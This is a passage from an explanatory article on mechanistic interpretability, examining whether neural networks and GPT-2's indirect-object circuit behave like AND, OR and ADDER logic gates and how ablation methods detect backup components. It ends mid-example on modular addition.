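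Even then, the rest of the system may react to the intervention. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, but birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect comes partly from the disturbance to other regions, so it makes the silenced region seem more important to singing than it is. Similarly, later components of a language model sometimes compensate when researchers remove an attention head, and the amount of compensation varies with the input.

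The fifth principle is to look for agreement at a more general level when the details differ. Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. They report a similar pattern for sparse autoencoders trained on the same model. Individual features can differ from one autoencoder to the next, but the sets of directions that the features span together are reproducible.

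## Networks trained on logical formulas

Larger logical formulas allow many more tests of a gate description than XOR does. If trained networks contain gates, they should still be easiest to find in networks trained on these formulas, because every input is exactly true or false and researchers know which function the network should compute.

### A transformer that tries every assignment

A 2-SAT formula joins clauses with AND, and each clause joins two variables, or their negations, with OR. An example is (a OR b) AND (b OR NOT c). The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. Here one does: a true, b false and c false. No assignment works for the following formula, because each of the four ways to set a and b makes one clause false:

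(a OR b) AND (a OR NOT b) AND (NOT a OR b) AND (NOT a OR NOT b)

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, trained a two-layer transformer on random formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. It classified 99.76% of new formulas correctly.

The transformer reads a formula token by token and gives its answer at the final colon. In the first layer, the attention head at the second variable of each clause attends mainly to that variable and the one before it. In the second layer, the heads attend mostly to the second variable of each clause. The first layer therefore seems to collect each clause in one place, and the second seems to decide whether the clauses can all be true together.

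The second layer's feed-forward network has 512 neurons, but only 34 of them noticeably affect the answer, and all 34 push it towards "satisfiable". Five variables have 32 possible assignments, and how strongly each neuron fires depends on which of these assignments make the formula true. The layer therefore seems to check the formula against every assignment. The last step is close to an OR, because each neuron's output weight is large enough for one strong activation to decide the answer.

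The individual neurons are less tidy. The simplest arrangement would be one neuron per assignment, but some neurons respond to several, and some fire less when a particular assignment works. Palumbo and colleagues therefore tried two descriptions of each neuron, counting it as on when its activation was above 0.5:

- **OR list:** the neuron is on if any assignment on its list makes the formula true.
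- **Decision tree:** a series of yes-or-no questions about the assignments determines whether the neuron is on. This can include assignments that turn it off.

Trying every assignment is practical only because the formulas have so few variables. A formula with 20 variables would have more than a million assignments. Efficient methods for 2-SAT exist, and someone who knew only that the network solves these formulas might have guessed that it uses one.

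### Four requirements for an explanation

Palumbo and colleagues set out axioms that a description must satisfy. They split the network into steps and require one step of the description for each. They also need a translation in both directions, from activations to symbols such as clauses and from symbols back to activations. Four axioms then compare the two:

1. Running the description from the original input predicts the network's state after each step.
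2. Each step of the description, given the network's actual state before that step, predicts the state after it.
3. Replacing all the network's steps up to some point with the description's steps leaves the final answer unchanged.
4. Replacing any single step leaves the final answer unchanged.

The first and third axioms catch errors that build up across steps. If a description has ten steps, each independently right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. The first two axioms also compare internal states directly, whereas interchange interventions usually compare only outputs.

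No description is right on every input, so Palumbo and colleagues measured how often each axiom fails. They reported the upper end of a 95% confidence interval:

| Part of the description | Internal state wrong | Final answer changed by replacement |
|---|---|---|
| First layer collects clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| The 34 neurons, as OR lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| The 34 neurons, as decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

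The description of the first layer matched its behavior on every test formula if (a OR b) and (b OR a) counted as the same clause. Counting them as the same is reasonable because they mean the same thing and the second layer responds to them in much the same way.

A formula counts as a failure if the description gets even one of the 34 neurons wrong, so the figures for the neurons are higher than the error rate per neuron. If the neurons' errors were independent, 18.2% would correspond to an error rate of about 0.6% per neuron, and 30.9% to about 1.1%.

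The OR lists are worse than the decision trees at predicting the neurons but better at preserving the answer. If every assignment is on at least one list, the lists together give "satisfiable" for exactly the formulas that are satisfiable, however badly they describe particular neurons. They then disagree with the network only where the network is wrong, which happens about 0.24% of the time. The 0.29% in the table is close to that, so it mainly shows that the OR lists solve 2-SAT. The 30.9% is a better measure of how well they describe this network.

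Describing neurons as true or false also leaves out how strongly they fire, which affects the network's last step. To translate "on" back into an activation, Palumbo and colleagues used 2, well above the cut-off of 0.5. Without this higher value, the decision-tree replacement changed the answer for about 25% of formulas and the OR-list replacement for 13%.

An error rate also depends on what counts as a match. Palumbo and colleagues applied the same axioms to a small transformer that another group had trained to add numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113). When they counted two intermediate states as equal if both led to the same later results, the error rate was 0.03%. When they required the states to agree after rounding to one decimal place, the error rate for one of the steps was 100%.

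### Superposition and codes

The 34 neurons share 32 assignments in an untidy way. Superposition takes such sharing further, with more features than neurons. For example, two units that can output negative numbers can carry three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is on, measuring the activations along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero. When the first two features are on, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears half as strong. This effect, called interference, is weakest when few features are on at once.

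Directions describe how a layer stores features, but not how it computes new ones. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) proposes an account of this computation called feature channel coding. Each clause has a code, which is a set of neurons. Every input to the clause has a positive weight on every neuron in the code, and each of these neurons computes the AND of the clause's inputs. The codes of different clauses can share neurons.

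Here is a small made-up network for the formula (a AND b) OR (c AND d) OR (e AND f):

- Neuron 1 is ReLU(a + b + c + d − 1).
- Neuron 2 is ReLU(a + b + e + f − 1).
- Neuron 3 is ReLU(c + d + e + f − 1).

The code for "a AND b" is neurons 1 and 2, the code for "c AND d" is neurons 1 and 3, and the code for "e AND f" is neurons 2 and 3. The network outputs "true" if the three activations add up to more than 1.5.

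| Inputs that are on | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | true | true |
| a, c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | false | false |
| a, c, e | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | true | false |

Neuron 1 responds the same way to a and b as it does to a and c, so it isn't an AND gate for any one clause. The network still gets both cases right, because a and b share two neurons while a and c share only one. In the last row, three inputs from three different clauses activate all three neurons, and the network gives the wrong answer.

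With only three clauses, it would be simpler to give each clause its own neuron, but codes become useful when there are many clauses. Twenty neurons form 190 pairs, so two-neuron codes could far outnumber the neurons. But the more the codes overlap, the more often unrelated inputs look like a complete clause. Adler and colleagues point out that using more neurons per code helps, because an accidental overlap then affects a smaller share of each code.

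### Reading a formula from trained weights

Adler and colleagues had shown in earlier work that such codes can compute many ANDs at once. They then tested whether ordinary training produces these codes. They trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output on a formula with eight two-variable clauses, such as "x₃ AND x₁₁", joined by OR. Each training example had between two and six inputs on.

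To find a pattern in the weights, which look disordered at first, Adler and colleagues placed the two inputs of each clause side by side and kept only the neurons with positive weights to the output. In each of these neurons, the two inputs of a clause had almost identical weights. For example, inputs x₃ and x₁₁ both had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Neuron 4 belonged to the codes of four clauses.

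Interference occurs in this network too. Inputs x₃ and x₄ belong to different clauses, but their codes share neurons 0 and 4, so turning both on sends some false evidence to the output. Neuron 3 counteracts this. It has positive weights from both x₃ and x₄ and a negative weight onto the output, so it fires and lowers the output. Its weights from x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs, so it has much less effect when those two inputs are on and their clause is true.

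The same trick works in the made-up network. A fourth neuron, ReLU(a − b + c − d + e − f), is 0 when only a and b are on and 3 when a, c and e are on. Subtracting it from the sum corrects the last row of the table. But the neuron is also 0 when b, d and f are on, so the network's output is still wrong in that case. Correcting every such combination would take more neurons of this kind.

The codes are regular enough for a simple program to recover the formula. For each input, the program finds the other input whose weights are most similar in size, ignoring signs, and treats the two as a clause. When the network had enough training data to learn its task well, the program almost always recovered the whole formula. This method requires prior knowledge that every variable appears in exactly one clause of two variables.

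The biases help distinguish AND from OR. A neuron that computes an AND needs a negative bias so that one input alone doesn't activate it, while a neuron that computes an OR needs almost no bias. Among neurons with positive output weights, the average bias was −0.61 in networks trained on formulas like the one above and 0.008 in networks trained on a plain OR of all their inputs. An exact AND gate for two inputs would have a bias of −1, so a typical neuron in the formula-trained networks fires a little when only one input is on.

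Knowing the formula doesn't always tell a researcher which gates to look for. Adler and colleagues also trained networks on formulas such as (a OR b) AND (c OR d), and expected OR gates in the hidden layer and an AND at the output. Instead, the networks used an equivalent form:

NOT ((NOT a AND NOT b) OR (NOT c AND NOT d))

The hidden neurons detected clauses whose inputs were both off, and their negative output weights turned the answer to "false".

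Adler and colleagues also tested how much of a network's behaviour the codes explain. They trained a network to decide whether a row of 128 bits contains four 1s in a row, using inputs whose 1s were all close together. The codes had an average of 12.8 neurons each. They then tried to find the runs using only these neurons' activations. This method missed 7.7% of the rows that contained a run and gave false alarms on 6.8% of those that did not, compared with 1.7% and 0.7% for the full network. It also found the exact position of every run in 83% of rows, although they had trained the network only to detect whether a run was present. The method ignored neurons with negative output weights, which may account for part of the difference in error rates.

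### When the codes run out of room

To find the limits of these codes, Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons on formulas with four-variable clauses. In each case, training errors began to appear when there were about as many clauses as hidden neurons.

A short calculation explains this. About half of the neurons had positive output weights, and about half of the weights into those neurons were positive. A network with 32 inputs and 32 neurons therefore has roughly 16 × 16 = 256 positive weights available for codes. Each clause uses four of them in each neuron of its code, so 32 clauses can have an average of two neurons each. Adler and colleagues measured almost exactly two. In networks of all three sizes, errors started once the average fell below about 1.5 to 2, so the networks seemed to have no other method.

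As the number of clauses grew, the pattern of four positive weights also became rarer, and by 64 clauses it was not much more common than in random weights. Reading the formula from the signs of the weights is therefore most reliable when the network has spare capacity.

These results are weaker evidence about superposition than about codes. The networks began to fail at one clause per neuron, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they did not really achieve superposition. By the same calculation, a network with twice as many inputs would have room for two clauses per neuron. Adler and colleagues also report that networks trained on two-variable clauses could handle many more clauses.

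The neurons were still polysemantic. The 16-neuron network had enough neurons for each of its eight clauses to have two of its own, but it used overlapping codes. Adler and colleagues suspect this happened because overlapping solutions far outnumber separate ones, so training is more likely to reach an overlapping one. If that is right, a polysemantic neuron is not by itself a sign that a network has run out of neurons.

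### How many trained neurons have only two values

In *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026) measured how gate-like trained neurons are. They trained ordinary ReLU networks on the complete truth tables of random formulas, then recorded each hidden neuron's activation on every possible input and counted how many different values each neuron took.

A logic gate has two possible outputs, so a neuron with three or more can't be a gate unless its outputs are rounded in some way. In the earlier XOR network A − 2B, neuron B = ReLU(x + y − 1) outputs only 0 or 1, but neuron A = ReLU(x + y) can output 0, 1 or 2, so it would need rounding to be a gate.

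Only about 11% of neurons in the first hidden layer had at most two output values. The average across all hidden layers was about 20%. Allowing deviations of up to 0.001 around two values made almost no difference. Even these figures may overstate how many neurons act like logic gates, because they include any neuron whose output never changes.

A ReLU neuron normally fails this test. For example, a neuron with no bias, two different positive weights and one negative weight already takes three values, 0 and the two positive weights, when its inputs are turned on one at a time. Li and colleagues proved that a neuron with ten random weights and no bias fails at least 98.8% of the time. By this comparison, training leaves more two-valued neurons than chance would, but most neurons still take several values.

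Li and colleagues also ran a looser test, using a cut-off to convert each neuron's activations to true or false. In the first layer, 46–48% of neurons exactly matched a single input, its negation or a two-input gate. When they compared neurons with gates acting on the previous layer, an average of 55–57% matched across all layers. However, most of the matches were with the constant TRUE, a gate that outputs true for every input.

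The choice of cut-off explains at least some of this. Li and colleagues counted a neuron as true whenever its activation was at least as high as when all the network's inputs were 0. Every neuron is therefore true on the all-zeros input, where AND, OR and XOR are all false, so no first-layer neuron could match any of these three gates. Neuron B in the XOR network is an exact AND gate, but its lowest activation is 0, which it has on (0, 0), so this test counts it as true on every input. The looser figures are a poor estimate of how many neurons act as gates. Searching for the best cut-off for each neuron, as Méloux and colleagues did, would find more gates, though it could also give one neuron several interpretations.

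The scarcity of two-valued neurons suggests that a diagram with one gate per neuron would misdescribe most of the neurons in these networks. Li and colleagues think it casts doubt on whether ordinary networks reason, but that doesn't follow. The XOR network gives the right answer on all four inputs precisely because neuron A counts, and the networks in this study got 98.7–99.9% of truth tables entirely right.

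### Networks built from gates

An alternative is to build the network so that a gate description must be correct. In Li and colleagues' design, each unit applies one of the 16 possible two-input gates. Training adjusts the probabilities of different connections and gates, and at the end each unit keeps the most likely ones, so every internal value is 0 or 1.

This design got 97.1% of truth tables entirely right, slightly fewer than the ordinary networks. Both kinds of network had seen the complete truth tables in training, so the comparison measures how well they fit a known function, not how well they generalise. Size can be a greater drawback. Li and colleagues' general construction allows for up to about 20,000 gates for a function of ten inputs, although functions that depend on only a few of their inputs need far fewer.

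A training method from September 2026 starts with the formula and builds the network afterwards. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, call it MACCHIATO, after Espresso, an older program for simplifying logical formulas. It works as follows:

1. Find the few inputs that, when flipped, most often change whether the current formula is right.
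2. Make a small truth table of the current formula's errors, using only those inputs.
3. Use Espresso to find a short formula for the errors.
4. Combine this correction with the current formula using XOR, which flips the answer wherever the correction is true.
5. Repeat, then convert the finished formula into a ReLU network.

In the finished network, small groups of neurons act as gates. For example, the AND of two inputs x and y is ReLU(x + y − 1) − ReLU(x + y − 2). The second neuron stops the output from rising above 1. Ghoukasian and Kratsios guarantee the gates only for inputs of 0 and 1, and each gate outputs only those values, as in Bates's hand-built circuits.

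The conversion needs two neurons for every AND term in the formula. For example, a formula with 12 inputs, 100 AND terms and 20 corrections becomes a network with layers of 24, 200, 40, 20 and 1 neurons.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios compared these networks with ordinary ReLU networks of the same depth and width. The targets were random functions that depended on only some of the inputs. The ordinary networks were more accurate in seven of eleven settings and less accurate in four. These six show the range:

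| Inputs that matter | Training examples | Inputs allowed per correction | Accuracy, built from gates | Accuracy, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 12 | 1,000 | 4 | 84.8% | 100.0% |
| 8 of 12 | 1,000 | 6 | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| 8 of 12 | 500 | 6 | 79.8% | 72.1% |
| 8 of 15 | 1,000 | 8 | 99.3% | 72.7% |
| 8 of 23 | 4,000 | 6 | 60.7% | 93.2% |
| 8 of 20 | all 1,048,576 | 6 | 91.8% | 100.0% |

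The method did best when data were scarce and each correction could use all the inputs that mattered. In practice, nobody would know in advance how many inputs matter. In the last row, both networks had seen every possible input, so the missing 8% comes from building the formula out of small corrections. That run took about 14 minutes, compared with 8 seconds for the ordinary network. Weight-sparse training, which forces most of a network's weights to zero, is a less strict compromise because it doesn't require any part to be a gate.

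With 23 inputs, the gate-built network was right only 60.7% of the time, although its gate description was exact. An exact description shows which rule a network has learned, but the rule can still be wrong. The description is also guaranteed to be exact only for the network as built. Ghoukasian and Kratsios suggest that the network could be a starting point for ordinary training, but further training can change the weights so that the gates are no longer exact.

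## AND and OR gates between parts of a language model

In language models, researchers often apply gate names to whole components, such as attention heads. The gate's inputs are earlier components, and its output is whether a later component performs its function. A language model has too many possible inputs to list in a truth table, so researchers infer the type of gate by removing or restoring components and watching the output.

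Much of this work studies how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs a task similar to the one with Juana and Kristi.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied incomplete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the paper measured the right name's score minus the wrong name's. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

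A simple method solves the task: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), remove any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that seems to work this way:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads act at the second "John". They signal that the name has appeared before, and where. Previous-token heads supply information that the induction heads need.
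2. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") pick up this signal at the end of the sentence and turn the next group's attention away from "John".
3. Three name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

Two more heads, called negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of the other heads with averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. They left the feed-forward networks in place. The circuit kept 87% of the lead.

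Wang and colleagues also removed all three name movers at once, and the lead fell by only 5%. Other heads were now copying the name, and the eight with the strongest effect were added to the circuit as "backup name movers". Before the removal, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied "John". Wang and colleagues guessed that backups develop because of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but they did not test this.

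Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest thinking of an attention head and its backup as an OR gate, because the model can work with either.

### Why removing one component at a time misses OR gates

Suppose a component has two inputs, A and B. In the table, 1 means the input keeps its activation from a normal prompt, and 0 means a researcher has replaced that activation with one from a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with different names.

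| A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who removes one input at a time starts in the top row, where both inputs are on, and moves to one of the two middle rows. Removing either input switches the AND gate off, so the researcher finds both inputs. The OR gate stays on because the other input is still on, so both of its inputs look irrelevant.

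The researcher can instead run the corrupted prompt, which is the bottom row, and restore one normal activation at a time. The OR gate then switches on in both middle rows, while the AND gate stays off, so its inputs look irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda call this procedure denoising and the earlier one noising, and warn that the two are not symmetric.

Most automated searches remove components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such search, ACDC. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing the activation on one connection at a time. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection.

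Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other methods on a toy transformer with a known OR gate. Two attention heads each output 1, and the next layer combines them with the ReLU formula for OR, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). The tests used zero as the replacement value.

- **ACDC** found one of the two heads. Deleting the first head it tried made no difference. The second was then the only one left, so deleting it did. The order of the search decides which head survives.
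- **Subnetwork probing**, which learns a set of components to keep by balancing accuracy against size, also found one head, along with several parts that play no role.
- **HISP**, which ranks heads by how much a tiny change in their activation would affect the output, found neither. With both heads at 1, the value inside the ReLU is −1, and the ReLU returns 0 for every number near −1.

Conmy and colleagues wrote that the toy problem has many easy fixes, but that it is less clear which would help with real language models.

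The faithfulness test doesn't reveal a missing input to an OR gate, because one input is enough to keep the gate on. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backup or negative name movers. Its lead was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46. They therefore proposed a second test, completeness, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups such as the name movers. But when they searched for the sets whose removal made the two differ most, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that even the 26-head circuit leaves out.

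### Finding the backups

The truth table also suggests how to find a backup. Removing B from an OR gate changes nothing while A is on, but switches the gate off once A is gone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this in *Conditional Co-Ablation* to search for backups. They measured the effect of removing each head both in the intact model and without the three name movers, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew.

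On their prompts, removing the name movers reduced the lead by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together reduced it by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. The ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

Gong and colleagues then repeated the search after removing other sets of three heads whose loss damaged the output about as much. The 94% fell to around 40%, slightly worse than guessing. The eight heads therefore respond to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

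This method requires the researcher to know which component to remove first. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, distinguishes backups from a harder case, in which several components are active at once and each is sufficient on its own, like two rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Removing any one of them has no effect, so the researcher doesn't know where to start and may have to search over sets of components. Mueller knew of no confirmed example of this case in a large language model.

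### Sorting connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines removing and restoring to label every connection in a circuit. Each gate consists of a receiver, such as an attention head, and the senders that feed it. The paper adds a third type of gate, the ADDER, in which each sender adds its own amount to the receiver's output. In a toy version with senders that contribute 1 and 1.5, the receiver outputs 2.5 with both, 1 or 1.5 with only one, and 0 with neither.

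| Gate | Receiver affects the output if | Removing one sender | Restoring one sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | all senders are present | large effect | little effect |
| OR | at least one sender is present | little effect | large effect |
| ADDER | any sender is present, and more so with each one | partial effect | partial effect |

The method searches for a circuit twice, once by removing connections and once by restoring them. Connections that appear only in the first circuit are AND connections, those that appear only in the second are OR connections, and those in both are ADDER connections. The two circuits need to be about the same size, because if the removal search keeps many more connections than the restoring search, some ADDER connections will appear only in the first circuit and be mislabeled as AND.

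To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same receiver in GPT-2 small and measured how far the output shifted. For AND gates, removing one connection shifted the output about as much as removing two. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. The OR result was almost guaranteed, because a connection gets that label only if the removal search found it unimportant. Comparing one removal with two is a better test of the AND and ADDER labels, because the searches that produced the labels did not directly include that comparison.

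The combined circuits were more complete. Taking one out of the model did more damage than taking out a removal-only circuit of the same size, because a removal-only circuit can miss one input of an OR gate. The combined circuits also varied less when Chen and colleagues repeated the search with different random seeds. But they did not match the full model's output any better, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit so far is mostly theoretical.

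The share of each type depended on the search method, across three tasks that included the indirect-object one:

| Search method | How it chooses connections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | tests them one at a time against a threshold | nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER |
| EAP | estimates each effect from gradients | far fewer OR |
| EdgePruning | learns which ones to keep | few AND, few OR, mostly ADDER |

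These shares therefore depend as much on the search as on GPT-2 small. EdgePruning, for example, evaluates connections individually, so it underestimates the importance of two connections that share the effect of one AND gate. The measured effects were more consistent. ADDER gates contributed clearly more to the output than the other two types, which contributed about equally. This is expected in a transformer, where each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers.

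Chen and colleagues also compared the gates found by ACDC with the roles that Wang and colleagues had given the heads. Senders in an AND gate usually had different roles. For example, an induction head needs both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. Senders in an OR gate nearly always had the same role, as when several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head. The three name movers feed the output through an ADDER. The gate labels fit the earlier account of the circuit fairly well, although both are based on the same kind of sentence.

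### How one sum can be either gate

A gate label also depends on the activations that the researcher compares. Take a component that is on whenever its two inputs add up to at least 1:

| Each input on the normal prompt | Replacement value | Neither replaced | One replaced | Both replaced | Looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2, on | 1, on | 0, off | OR |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.2, on | 0.6, off | 0, off | AND |
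| 0.6 | 0.45 | 1.2, on | 1.05, on | 0.9, off | OR |

The component is the same in every row. The second row differs from the first only in the normal prompt, which produces weaker inputs, and the third differs from the second only in the replacement. If one input is 1 and the other is 0.6, with zero as the replacement, the component's output depends only on the first input, so it is neither gate. "On when the sum reaches 1" is a better description because it covers all of these cases.

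The choice of measurement can have the same effect. Suppose the right name's lead is a + b − 1, where a and b are both 2. The lead is 3 at first, 1 if either a or b is removed, and −1 if both are removed. This is an ADDER if we measure the lead, but an OR gate if we measure only whether the model picks the right name, because that changes only when both are gone. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend the lead for exploring a circuit because it also registers partial effects.

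Something similar happens in real models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examined the indirect-object task in six models and found sets of directions that carry the task at two places, the second mention of the subject and the end of the sentence. The study scored how well each model could still tell the right name from the wrong one, with 1 for perfect and 0.5 for chance. In five models, the two places behaved like the inputs to an OR gate. Removing a small set of directions at one place left a score between 0.72 and 0.97, while removing the sets at both places lowered it to 0.55 or less. But in GPT-2 Medium, removing a larger set at either place was enough to break the task, as with an AND gate. In GPT-2 Large and LLaMA-3.1, removing the larger set at just one place did not break the task.

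The choice of corrupted prompt can also determine whether researchers find a component at all. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences where the repeated name stood in a different position. This reduced the lead by at least 88% as much as replacing the S-inhibition heads did. When they used sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the fall was less than 8% as large. The duplicate-token and induction heads mainly pass on a position, so a researcher who changed only the names would probably leave them out of the circuit.

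### Whether a backup head works like a switch

An exact OR gate would compensate fully for a lost input, but real backup components compensate only partly. In a study cited by Heimersheim and Nanda, the backups made up about 70% of the loss, so removing the original component still had a visible effect. Backups are also not the only source of compensation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten heads that retrieve information in GPT-2 XL triggered a recovery of 0.97 in the lead. Other components supplied 0.51 of this by contributing more, and the rest came from heads that normally suppress copying and from the final rescaling step.

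An OR gate should also ignore a partial loss of one input, as long as the other is on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested how components respond when a signal weakens gradually. They mostly used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from the value for a true statement to the value for a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured the contribution of later components at each step.

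The contributions changed roughly linearly with the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those opposed the verdict more strongly as the signal grew. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the contributions at the steps between them with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed a line, and all seven opposed the signal.

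On this account, a backup doesn't wait for a failure. As a made-up example, let a main head contribute p to the lead and a backup contribute 1.5 − 0.7p:

| Main head | Backup | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 1.95 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The backup head follows the same formula in every row. Comparing only the first and last rows would hide this, because the head's output counts against the right answer in the first and for it in the last. The OR description correctly predicts that the right name stays ahead without the main head, but it wrongly predicts that halving the main head's contribution will have no effect.

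Gong and colleagues describe backup heads as dormant, so the two groups disagree about what these heads do in the intact model. The straight line is good evidence against a sudden switch over the range Ahmad and colleagues tested. But the responses levelled off under stronger interventions, and three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small did not fit the line.

### The circuit on altered prompts

If GPT-2 small chose a name only by removing repeated ones, it would have nothing left to output when a sentence repeats both names. Putting "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to" produces such a sentence. Wang and colleagues tested sentences like this, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of them, up from 0.7%. When the extra mention was of "John" instead of "Mary", it preferred the wrong name in 0.4%. The description correctly predicted which change would cause more errors, but it doesn't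 explain why the model was still right more than three-quarters of the time.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the 26-head circuit itself on such prompts, with 200 sentences of each kind. The table gives the average lead of the right name:

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
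|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit's lead was about 10% smaller than the model's on the original prompts, but 2.6 times the model's when "Mary" appeared three times. According to the circuit's description, it should not have been able to do the task with those prompts.

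Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit. On the original prompts, only the second "John" needs a connection to the duplicate-token heads, so researchers keep that connection and replace the activations on the others with averages. On the new prompts, the full model detects that "Mary" is repeated too, and one of its S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the circuit, that head doesn't receive the information that "Mary" is repeated, and it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary". The circuit gets the right answer because the connections researchers kept already mark "John" as the name to avoid.

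Restoring the missing connections largely fixed the problem. The original circuit has 110 connections. Adding 10 for the second "Mary" brought the circuit's lead to 77% of the model's, and adding another 10 for the third brought it to 79%. Nainani and colleagues also searched the whole model again and found no important new heads. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The heads do keep their roles on the new prompts, but the circuit as first published predicted the model's behaviour badly when "Mary" appeared more than once.

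The repaired circuit also helps explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. Both the model and the circuit did better when "Mary" came before "John" in the first clause. Nainani and colleagues found that one previous-token head attends far more to whichever name comes first, so the choice depends partly on word order, which the three-step method leaves out. Word order also affects the circuit for the original task. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) compared "When Mary and John" with "When John and Mary" in GPT-2 small and found that somewhat different circuits produced the same correct answer.

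## How language models add numbers

The textbook gate circuit for addition works through binary numbers one column at a time. Given bits a and b and a carry c from the column to the right, the column's digit in the sum is a XOR b XOR c, and the column passes on a carry if at least two of the three are 1. To add 3 (011) and 1 (001), the right-hand column gives 0 and carries 1, the middle column does the same, and the left-hand column gives 1. The result is 100, or 4.

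Bates's hand-built networks add binary numbers with logic gates, and trained networks could in principle learn to do the same. Researchers have examined quite a few networks that learned to add, and most of the methods they describe use no carry bit.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. Each number from 0 to 112 is a separate token, so the network never receives digits or bits. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and soon got all of these right while failing on the rest. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

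The method it learned treats numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock. The steps are easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 is 1:

1. **Turn each number into an angle, and store its cosine and sine.** Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees, stored as (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, stored as (0, 1).
2. **Combine the two with trigonometric identities.** The cosine of the total angle is cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87. The sine is sin a cos b + cos a sin b = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These belong to 30 degrees, or one o'clock.
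3. **Score every possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the result.** The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The right answer leads by only 0.13. On a circle with 113 positions, its neighbours would score 0.998 and the lead would almost vanish. The network solves this by using several circles at once, with a different angle for each step. On the 12-hour clock, a second circle could move 150 degrees per hour, so that the numbers go round five times:

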